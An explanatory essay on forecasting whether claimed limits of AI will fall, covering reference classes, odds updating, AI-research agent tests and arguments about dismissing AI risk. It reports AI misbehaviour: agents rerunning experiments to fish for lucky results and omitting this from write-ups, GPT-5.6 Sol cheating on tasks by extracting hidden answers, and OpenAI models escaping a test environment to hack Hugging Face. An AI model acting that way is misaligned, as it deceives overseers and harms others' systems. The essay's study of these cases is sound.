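A new claim belongs to many classes of claims, and the share of past claims that were refuted can differ widely between them. Suppose someone claims in December 2026 that, by the end of 2032, no AI will score above 0.5 at predicting teenagers' school grades from survey data collected up to age nine. On the scale used here, which comes from the Fragile Families study, a perfect model scores 1.

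| Reference class | Record | Chance that AI refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known declared challenges | 7 of 10 fell within six years | 70% |
| Tasks in the 2016 survey | AI did 10 of 32 by early 2023 | 31% |
| Outcomes in the Fragile Families study | None of 6 reached a score of 0.5 | 0%, or 13% by Laplace's rule |

The first row leaves out the forecasting challenge, because people dispute its result, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage, because it is less than six years old. This class consists of famous cases, so the rate is probably too high. The survey tasks are a fairer sample, but predicting a child's grades has little in common with writing code or playing video games.

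The third class is the most similar to the new claim but contains the least evidence. All six outcomes come from the same families and the same contest, so they amount to little more than one case. One contest also doesn't show how much methods could improve in six years. The 13 percent from this class is therefore no more reliable than the other figures.

Narrow classes work better when they contain many separate cases. Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* gives the example of 49 highly cited medical studies that had each found a treatment worked. Later research contradicted 16 percent of them and found weaker effects in another 16 percent. A doctor reading about a new drug would do better to use those figures than Laudan's six in seven.

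Boge's question helps in choosing among the classes. Anyone who uses the record of chess and language tests to judge whether AI will predict school grades should be able to explain what the tasks have in common. It isn't enough that people said AI couldn't do any of them, because that describes the people making the claims rather than what makes the tasks hard for AI.

### Can old claims represent new ones?

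Fahrbach also argues that Laudan's examples come from an unrepresentative period. The number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries, so at least 95 percent of all scientific work dates from after 1915. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before then.

Mizrahi used random sampling instead in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He drew 40 of the 1,046 entries he found in three reference works and checked whether scientists still accepted the things they had proposed to exist. Scientists still accepted 32, had abandoned 3 and were debating 5. But two of the three works were dictionaries of chemistry and physics, which have more reason to include ideas that scientists still use than abandoned ones, so his sample may be biased in the opposite direction from Laudan's.

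Claims about AI's limits have multiplied even faster. Kostikova and colleagues found so many recent papers on the limitations of language models that most written claims probably date from after 2022. The famous old claims can't represent these newer ones, because Dreyfus and Lighthill wrote about what computers could never do or would fail to do for decades, while many recent papers only report what certain models get wrong now.

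Still, a claim isn't safe just because it is recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brad Wray's reply to Fahrbach that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have dismissed the older failures in the same way, and many of their theories failed too. Similarly, a sceptic in 2019 could have said that chess and Go were only games and that conversation was different. The encyclopedia responds to Wray that later scientists may have better evidence for their theories than earlier ones had. A sceptic about AI can say the same, but only by pointing to better evidence for the new limit.

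Later models can't refute a claim about the models of 2026, but a recent claim about the future can be less safe than an older one. For example, a claim that AI will not solve a certain kind of mathematics problem by 2032 is probably less safe than a similar claim was in 1990.

### Do successes in one area transfer to another?

In 2022 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in detail against relying on the record of past refutations. Their essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes what they considered the field's central dogma, that researchers can solve a new learning problem just by collecting examples and applying the same general methods. They thought this ignored the differences between kinds of problem, and that researchers who had proved sceptics wrong about one kind were too quick to dismiss warnings about another, such as predicting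 how well someone will do a job.

The AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that building expert knowledge into AI systems holds back progress. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that his examples, including chess, Go and computer vision, were narrow tasks with clear right answers. In car financing, by contrast, a team of data scientists had struggled even to define what their system should predict.

Events since 2022 count against part of this argument. Language models now write programs, prove theorems, answer common-sense questions and hold conversations. Critics had given different reasons why machines would struggle with each of these. Most conversations have no single right answer, so a general method can succeed at tasks that lack one. A reader commenting on the essay had already objected that language as a whole is not a narrow domain like chess.

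Deep learning's success also affects how we should count causes. Twenty refutations by deep learning are only one case if we're asking whether researchers will invent another method as powerful. To estimate whether deep learning will overcome another obstacle, however, we can count each different obstacle as a separate test. If it had overcome eight and failed at two so far, Laplace's rule would give 9/12, or 75 percent, for the next. We would still need to choose the obstacles fairly, and the two failures might not be final, because a method may succeed after failing for ten years.

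The essay's argument about social prediction has held up better, though not in its original wording, which called prediction the one thing deep learning is "really bad at". By summer 2026, the best bots on Metaculus had almost tied with professional forecasters, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already added a correction explaining that they meant the low accuracy of research on social prediction, where complex methods struggle to beat simple statistical ones. Bots that match people don't refute this claim, since people are often poor forecasters too.

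The bots' results also don't show that AI can predict an individual's life. A bot can look up news about an election, but the important events in a child's next six years haven't happened yet. The Danish model that predicted early deaths better than existing methods shows that some outcomes are more predictable than others. It is a reason to expect progress in predicting similar medical outcomes, but a much weaker reason to expect progress in predicting evictions.

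The argument about deployment has also held up fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that products often take five or ten years to reach the mass market after a successful prototype, and that rare failures matter much more in medicine and driving than in online advertising. Driverless cars have taken even longer. Sixteen years after Google announced its first tests on public roads, Waymo's cars still could not use California's freeways. Neural networks had refuted many old claims about image recognition by 2016, but those refutations were a poor guide to how many radiologists hospitals would want ten years later.

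## How should a researcher put a probability on a new claim?

The record of past refutations can give a new claim a starting probability. The final figure also has to reflect the evidence about that particular claim, which for AI can go out of date within months. One way to combine the two takes seven steps:

1. Rewrite the claim so that it names the class of systems, the ability, the test and the date.
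2. Work out whether the claim rests on a proof, a mechanism, a trend or a present failure.
3. Check that the evidence comes from current models and serious elicitation.
4. Choose at least two reference classes and take a starting probability from each.
5. Adjust for the specific evidence, using odds and likelihood ratios.
6. Write down what would change the estimate.
7. Record the estimate so that someone can score it later.

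The claim "AI agents cannot invent training methods as good as those of human researchers" is a good example because several groups tested it, or a similar one, in 2026. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task with tools, such as software for running experiments.

### Making the claim testable

"As good as" could mean one invention that matches one human invention, or a steady supply of them. "Invent" could include small changes to a known technique. A testable version has to choose, for example:

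*No publicly available AI agent, working without human guidance after its first instructions, will devise a new training method that matches the gain from a recent human method it has not seen. People outside the company that made the agent must run the test.*

The researcher can make three forecasts, each with a different time limit. "Now" covers agents that were public on 5 December 2026, with three months for someone to test them. "Within two years" covers any agent up to 5 December 2028, and "ever" has no deadline. The first two forecasts are void if nobody runs such a test in time.

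The second step matters because some grounds for a claim last longer than others. A proof holds as long as its premises do. A mechanism, a reason why the method must fail, holds until someone finds another way to do the task. A trend can change, and the next model may succeed where current ones fail.

This claim rests mostly on present failures, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes a possible mechanism. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Nobody has offered a proof, and the claim has few of the other marks of a well-grounded limit.

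### What the tests found

In the most direct test, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training method, a way of improving a model after its initial training on text. Each agent got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours on GPUs, the processors that train neural networks, but no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper.

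GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) say a generous reading would give Sol 35 percent. But Sol's method made training much slower, and comparing only its legitimate part at similar training times gives 15 percent. That gain also seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

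Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still didn't match its results. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

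In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

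The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial data, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but failed in similar ways.

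METR found a similar gap in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. But Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

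In other experiments, AI models have made small inventions. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable added new ideas to a record-holding program for training an image classifier quickly, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents research optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method.

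METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is newer still but concerns people working with AI. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The claim is about agents working alone, so this 1.8-fold speed-up isn't direct evidence for or against it.

### How far to trust the failures

The tests used good models and large budgets, but it's somewhat doubtful that they elicited the models' full abilities. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, the 2 percent result may be a poor measure of what the underlying model could do.

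A model's score also depends on the test settings. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after two changes, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The standard software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its oldest messages. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages helped the model learn as it played.

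The samples are also small. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, including two pilots, and all five failed. If the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 45 percent, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The failures had similar causes, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a shared fault in the set-up.

The human baseline is also high, because SDPO worked well enough to publish. Most human ideas don't, and a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall well short of SDPO. Epoch AI's result is therefore evidence that agents fell short of a human success, which is what the claim is about, but it doesn't show that they do worse than the average researcher.

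### Working out the odds

The fourth step needs reference classes. One is the ten well-known declared challenges already used for the claim about school grades. Four of them were overcome within two years and none within three months, so Laplace's rule gives probabilities of 5/12 for two years and 1/12 for three months. Both are probably too high, since these are famous cases.

The other class is the 2016 survey, in which AI did 10 of 32 tasks in about six and a half years. If tasks fell at a constant rate, the share that would fall in two years is

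1 − (22/32)^(2 ÷ 6.5) ≈ 11 percent

and the same formula gives about 1.4 percent for three months. These are probably too low, because AI now progresses faster than it did in 2016.

The fifth step uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 75 percent means odds of 3. Evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

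The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI will pass the test, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI won't. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

The likelihood ratios below are illustrative judgements, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones. The starting odds are the geometric mean of the two classes' odds (the square root of their product), which weights the classes equally.

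| Step | Now | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Declared challenges | 8% (odds 0.091) | 42% (odds 0.71) |
| Tasks in the 2016 survey | 1.4% (odds 0.015) | 11% (odds 0.12) |
| Starting odds | 0.036 | 0.30 |
| Agents failed in 2026 | × 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8) | × 0.67 (0.6 ÷ 0.9) |
| AI is improving quickly | × 2 (0.6 ÷ 0.3) | × 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1) |
| AI has found new algorithms | × 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2) | × 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2) |
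| Final odds | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Illustrative probability that AI passes | 5% | 78% |

The failures are strong evidence against success now but only weak evidence against success by 2028, because today's systems would probably fail even if systems will pass by then. Todd adds that a rise in score from 2 to 4 percent can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20. If that applies here, 15 percent is fewer than three doublings from 100.

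The ratio of 6 for rapid improvement is the most debatable number in the table. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled supports a high ratio. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also concluded that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and that no bottleneck has appeared that would stop it. But outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

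Time horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

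Some evidence also points to slower progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks at Epoch AI met Epoch's standard for employees. A researcher who finds this evidence persuasive might lower the ratio from 6 to 3, which gives a probability of 64 percent for two years.

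The choice of reference class matters just as much. The estimate is 59 percent starting from the 2016 survey alone and 90 percent from the declared challenges alone, so "somewhere between 60 and 90 percent" is a better summary than 78 percent.

Multiplying ratios also risks counting the same evidence twice. Better models partly explain both the rapid improvement and the new algorithms, such as Claude's for 3SUM. The ratio for the algorithms should therefore reflect only the evidence they add for someone who already knows how fast AI is improving, which is why it is only 3.

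Two people can reasonably update by different amounts on the same report. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after reading METR's assessment, because he already expected something like it. After reading it, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. He reasons that a doubling of pace without a shortage of computing power refutes the strongest claims about such shortages, but that a shortage could still come later.

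### The probability for "ever"

The record can't supply a figure for "ever", but the probability of eventual success can't be lower than the 78 percent for two years. If AI hasn't passed by then, it could still pass later. Human brains are physical systems that invent training methods, and nobody has given a reason why only brains could do it. On the other hand, governments might ban the research, a catastrophe might end it, or some unknown obstacle might turn out to be permanent. Giving eventual success a 90 percent chance in that case, the calculation is

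0.78 + 0.22 × 0.90 ≈ 0.98

| Version of the claim | Illustrative probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| No agent available now can do it | 95% |
| No agent will do it within two years | 22% |
| No agent will ever do it | 2% |

The sixth step is to say in advance which results would change the estimate. Suppose that at the end of 2027 the best agent still achieves less than a third of a new human method's gain. If this result has a 15 percent chance when AI will pass by December 2028 and a 60 percent chance when it won't, the likelihood ratio is 0.25. The odds would fall from 3.6 to 0.9, and the probability from 78 to 47 percent. If an agent reached 80 percent of the gain instead, the probability would rise.

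### Scoring the forecast

The last step is to record the exact claim, the date, the probability and who will decide the outcome. Once the outcomes are known, the Brier score measures how good a set of forecasts was. It is the average squared error of the forecasts, and Levermore used it on the 2016 survey.

Kirgis and colleagues provide a small example, because they asked twelve collaborators for predictions before telling them any results. The median forecast gave a 30 percent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, which did not happen. It gave a 60 percent chance that the agents would find something of interest to the original researchers, which did happen. The score is

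((0.30 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)²) ÷ 2 = (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.125

This beats the score of 0.25 that answering 50 percent every time would get. But two forecasts about one experiment are far too few to show skill, and the group did badly elsewhere. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of engineering errors, but the agents did not.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 20 percent chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20 percent:

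0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.128 + 0.032

Saying "impossible" would give an expected score of 0.20, so a critic who exaggerates a doubt into a "never" will score worse on average than one who states the doubt accurately.

### What bets and registered forecasts add

A bet gives both sides a reason to specify a test. In 2022, image generators often muddled the parts of a complicated scene. That June, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that this would change by June 2025. They chose five descriptions, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if a model got every detail right for three of the five, with ten attempts at each.

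Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won the bet with Google's Imagen. But the images showed robots in place of people, because Imagen would not draw human figures, and readers disagreed about whether some details were right. Vitor didn't accept the result, and Alexander withdrew his claim. In July 2025, Alexander announced that he had won with ChatGPT's newer image generator.

The bet's terms were unusually clear, but they didn't cover a model that refused to draw people. Depending on how that dispute is resolved, AI met the challenge after either three months or nearly three years. The bet also didn't settle Alexander's original argument that larger models would be enough to solve the problem, because the later systems differed in more than size.

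Bets can take a long time to settle. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, mentions winning a bet on self-driving cars that he made in 2010 and that came due in March 2026. Bets also reveal little about how confident people are. Someone who accepts an even bet to make money should think the chance of winning is above 50 percent, but their estimate could be 55 percent or 99 percent.

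A registered forecast, which the forecaster dates and publishes before the outcome is known, can give the whole range. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By 5 March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

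In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to her original median. They used a new, harder set of tasks, so the result doesn't settle whether her forecast was right. But it suggests that her first estimate may have been better than she thought in March, and anyone can check this because she published the numbers. The change in tasks also shows why a forecast should name the version of the test it uses.

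### Reporting a negative result

Many disputes about AI's limits begin with a failed test that somebody reports too broadly. A useful report of a failure names:

- the exact model, and any restrictions its developer placed on it;
- the date of the test;
- the elicitation, including prompts, tools, settings, budget and number of attempts;
- the human baseline, meaning who did the same task, in how much time, and how well.

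The claim should also say "did not" rather than "cannot" unless there is a proof of impossibility. By these standards, Epoch AI's result would read: "In tests reported in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not match one published human training method. With 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, they achieved 15 and 2 percent of its gain, respectively."

Even careful researchers can generalize too far from their results. Kirgis and colleagues list their study's limitations at length, disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself, and publish their records. Yet they write that their results are early evidence that "today's frontier models cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". They tested two models on two questions and did not include Anthropic's strongest model.

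Researchers also need to report which scoring rules they chose. In June 2026 METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

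One objection is that companies can exploit this caution. They make broad claims about what AI can do, while critics have to limit theirs to one model on one date. A company can dismiss every failure by saying the next model will fix it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* relays OpenAI's claim that Sol had trained another model largely by itself. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on Sol doesn't mention this.

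The objection is right that the two sides face unequal demands. The remedy is to hold claims of success to the same standard. A company should say which model did the task, how much people helped, how many attempts failed, and how well people do the same task. If it says a new model has overcome a reported failure, it should run the same test and publish the result. Until it does, a buyer or regulator can act on the failure as reported, because deciding whether to rely on today's product doesn't require proof that no future product will work. Exaggerated criticism helps the company more than careful criticism does, because of the danger Bowman saw in underclaiming.

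## Can a claimed limit on AI justify dismissing its risks?

A reported failure is a good reason not to rely on today's product. Some people also treat a claimed limit as a reason not to prepare for a danger from AI, which makes sense only if the limit lasts. Their argument runs:

1. To do a certain kind of harm, an AI would need a certain ability.
2. AI cannot acquire that ability.
3. So nobody needs to prepare for that harm.

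Suppose a bank lets customers approve transfers by phone because it believes no software can imitate a person's voice. The bank could lose money in three ways. The belief might be false. It might be true, but a fraudster could fool the staff with a forged email instead. Or it might be true today, but software could learn to imitate voices within a year, while the bank needs three years to replace its phone system.

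### Who has argued this way

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the reasons people give for not worrying about AI by the mistake they see in each. Some skeptics say that dangerous AI is hundreds or thousands of years away, and others say that it is impossible. The survey is not neutral, since its headings label both positions as illusions.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the impossibility claims by saying that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. This again argues from the past, which they call "shaky ground" when sceptics rely on it. They have a better reply to the claim that dangerous AI is far off. Safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, so a long wait doesn't prove that there is time to spare.

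The best-known dismissal compares the danger to overpopulation on Mars. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison in an interview reposted in Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015). In the full text, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng says that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that it is "just not productive to work on that right now". So he dismissed the risk without claiming it was impossible. In another version of the remark, which Montgomery (2023) quotes in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, he allows that there could be killer robots in the far future. In 2016 Ng told a conference that he didn't object to committees studying the risk but didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

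Ng went further in a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity, and thought fear of it was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". He reasoned that nearly all of deep learning's value came from labelled examples, which are in limited supply. Developers later got around this limit by training language models on ordinary text. Ng had mentioned learning without labels as a promising alternative, and wrote that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. If that was true, he had little basis for thinking the danger was centuries away.

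Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending heavily on making AI more capable. In a passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he suggests that a closer comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison assumes, in turn, that present research leads towards dangerous AI.

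Yann LeCun's statements are harder to classify because he has given several different reasons. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun answered that this should wait until people had at least some idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. That answer is about what to work on first and doesn't claim a permanent limit. But when a reporter asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

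In October 2026 Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that it improves too gradually for a sudden takeover. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also reports him saying that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. An AI would need software skills for hacking, so his exception covers one of the nearer dangers.

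LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on any limit. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents in which AI agents attacked other companies' systems were "totally preventable" and came from poor oversight and badly designed test environments. He may well be right, but someone still has to prevent such incidents. In April he had also said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous", according to Brown University (2026), which implies that an AI can be dangerous because it lacks an ability.

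Landgrebe and Smith come closest to dismissing AI's risks on the basis of a claimed limit. They hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible, treat the idea that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction as hyperbole, and subtitled their book "AI without fear". If they are right about the limit, and a machine would need general intelligence to rule the world, then no machine will rule it. But the subtitle suggests that AI poses no other dangers either, and they write in their own article that code written by language models too often causes outages after companies deploy it, because the models can't take the wider design of a program into account.

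### Harm without the missing ability

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, some readers responded that the models had no intentions of their own, and others that they weren't sentient. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that the models aren't sentient as people are, but argues that this matters little to a company whose servers are under attack.

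The attack refutes the claim that an AI must be sentient to do serious harm. It doesn't show that today's models could kill everyone, which would presumably take far greater abilities. A correct claim about AI's limits might therefore rule out the largest dangers but not smaller ones, so anyone who uses such a claim should say which harm it rules out.

### Sceptics who do not rely on a limit

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical for other reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, because organisations adopt even very capable technology slowly and people can decide how much control to give it. A new ability doesn't refute this view, but rapid adoption in dangerous settings or failed safeguards would count against it. They also want society to prepare, mainly by building resilience, the capacity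 to absorb damage and recover.

Cyberattacks are an early test of their view, with mixed results. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that by September 2026 software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Slow adoption would produce that kind of delay. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so criminals had evidently not needed decades to adopt AI. But the agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This suggests that familiar precautions still help.

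A person can doubt deep learning and still fear it, as Marcus does. He argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that there is a lot to worry about whether or not superintelligence is near. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the problem with language models is that "you can't really align them", meaning that developers can't reliably get them to do what people want. So he sees this limit on what developers can achieve as a reason for regulation.

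In autumn 2026, Gary Marcus called for both regulation and legal liability in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* and warned that AI would cost lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He nevertheless rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but says he has never seen a careful account of how this would kill every human.

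### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the next day's *Times* and, by his own account, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In a chain reaction, a neutron hits a nucleus and knocks out two more neutrons, each of which can hit another nucleus, so the energy released grows very quickly.

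Rutherford had a good reason for his view. Physicists were firing protons at nuclei, which repel protons because both have a positive charge. Nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. But neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered a year earlier in Rutherford's laboratory, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Rutherford's argument was sound for experiments with protons, but he had applied it to every method.

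Russell tells this story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to show that one idea can remove an obstacle almost overnight. He warns against betting humanity's future on AI researchers failing.

The story supports a weaker lesson than it seems to. Szilard had an idea in 1933, but he didn't know of any element in which it would work. After years of searching, he wrote to the British Admiralty in December 1938 to suggest withdrawing the patent it was keeping secret for him. That month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. The first reactor ran in 1942 and the first bomb exploded in 1945, 12 years after Rutherford's dismissal. Rutherford may also have been less dismissive than he sounded, since the historian John Jenkin found that he privately advised the British government to keep an eye on the matter.

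It is also a single case, and people retell it because the expert was wrong. In the atomic bomb project, a claimed limit held. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere by starting nuclear fusion in its nitrogen. His colleagues calculated that the burning gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Their argument had explicit premises and numbers that other physicists could check. A claimed limit can therefore justify dismissing a risk, but in this case the physicists went ahead only after doing the calculation.

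### A limit that lapsed within months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, a small network with weak defences, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this didn't show whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI was expressing uncertainty rather than claiming a limit, but a company with good security could easily have taken comfort from the caveat.

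AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the model broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

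These results refute the claim that models can break into only weakly defended networks. They do not show whether a model could beat a network that people are actively defending. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use.

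AISI's own forecasts had also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Over a year, the first estimate implies tasks nearly three times as long, and the second almost six times. Newer models then beat the February projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

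Cyber defences were not keeping up with AI. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that AI can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If planners wait for proof that AI has passed a claimed limit before fixing such weaknesses, the repairs may take longer than AI's next advance.

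### How likely does a danger have to be?

In 1939 Fermi told the physicist Isidor Rabi that a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it.

His point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose preparation costs 10 and would avert a loss of 1,000. If the loss has probability *p* without preparation, preparing is worthwhile when

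*p* × 1,000 > 10

which means when *p* is above 1 percent. In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would avert. A sceptic who is 95 percent sure of a limit can therefore still have reason to prepare.

The threshold applies to the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability that AI gains the ability. If there is a 5 percent chance that AI gains the ability, and a one in four chance that the loss would follow, the probability of the loss is 1.25 percent, just above the threshold. If the loss would follow only one time in ten, the probability is 0.5 percent, below the threshold, and the sceptic can reasonably do nothing.

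The cost of the measure matters just as much. If a pause in AI development cost 300 and averted the same loss, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of that loss were above 30 percent. Someone could therefore reject the pause and support cheap monitoring without changing their mind about what AI can do.

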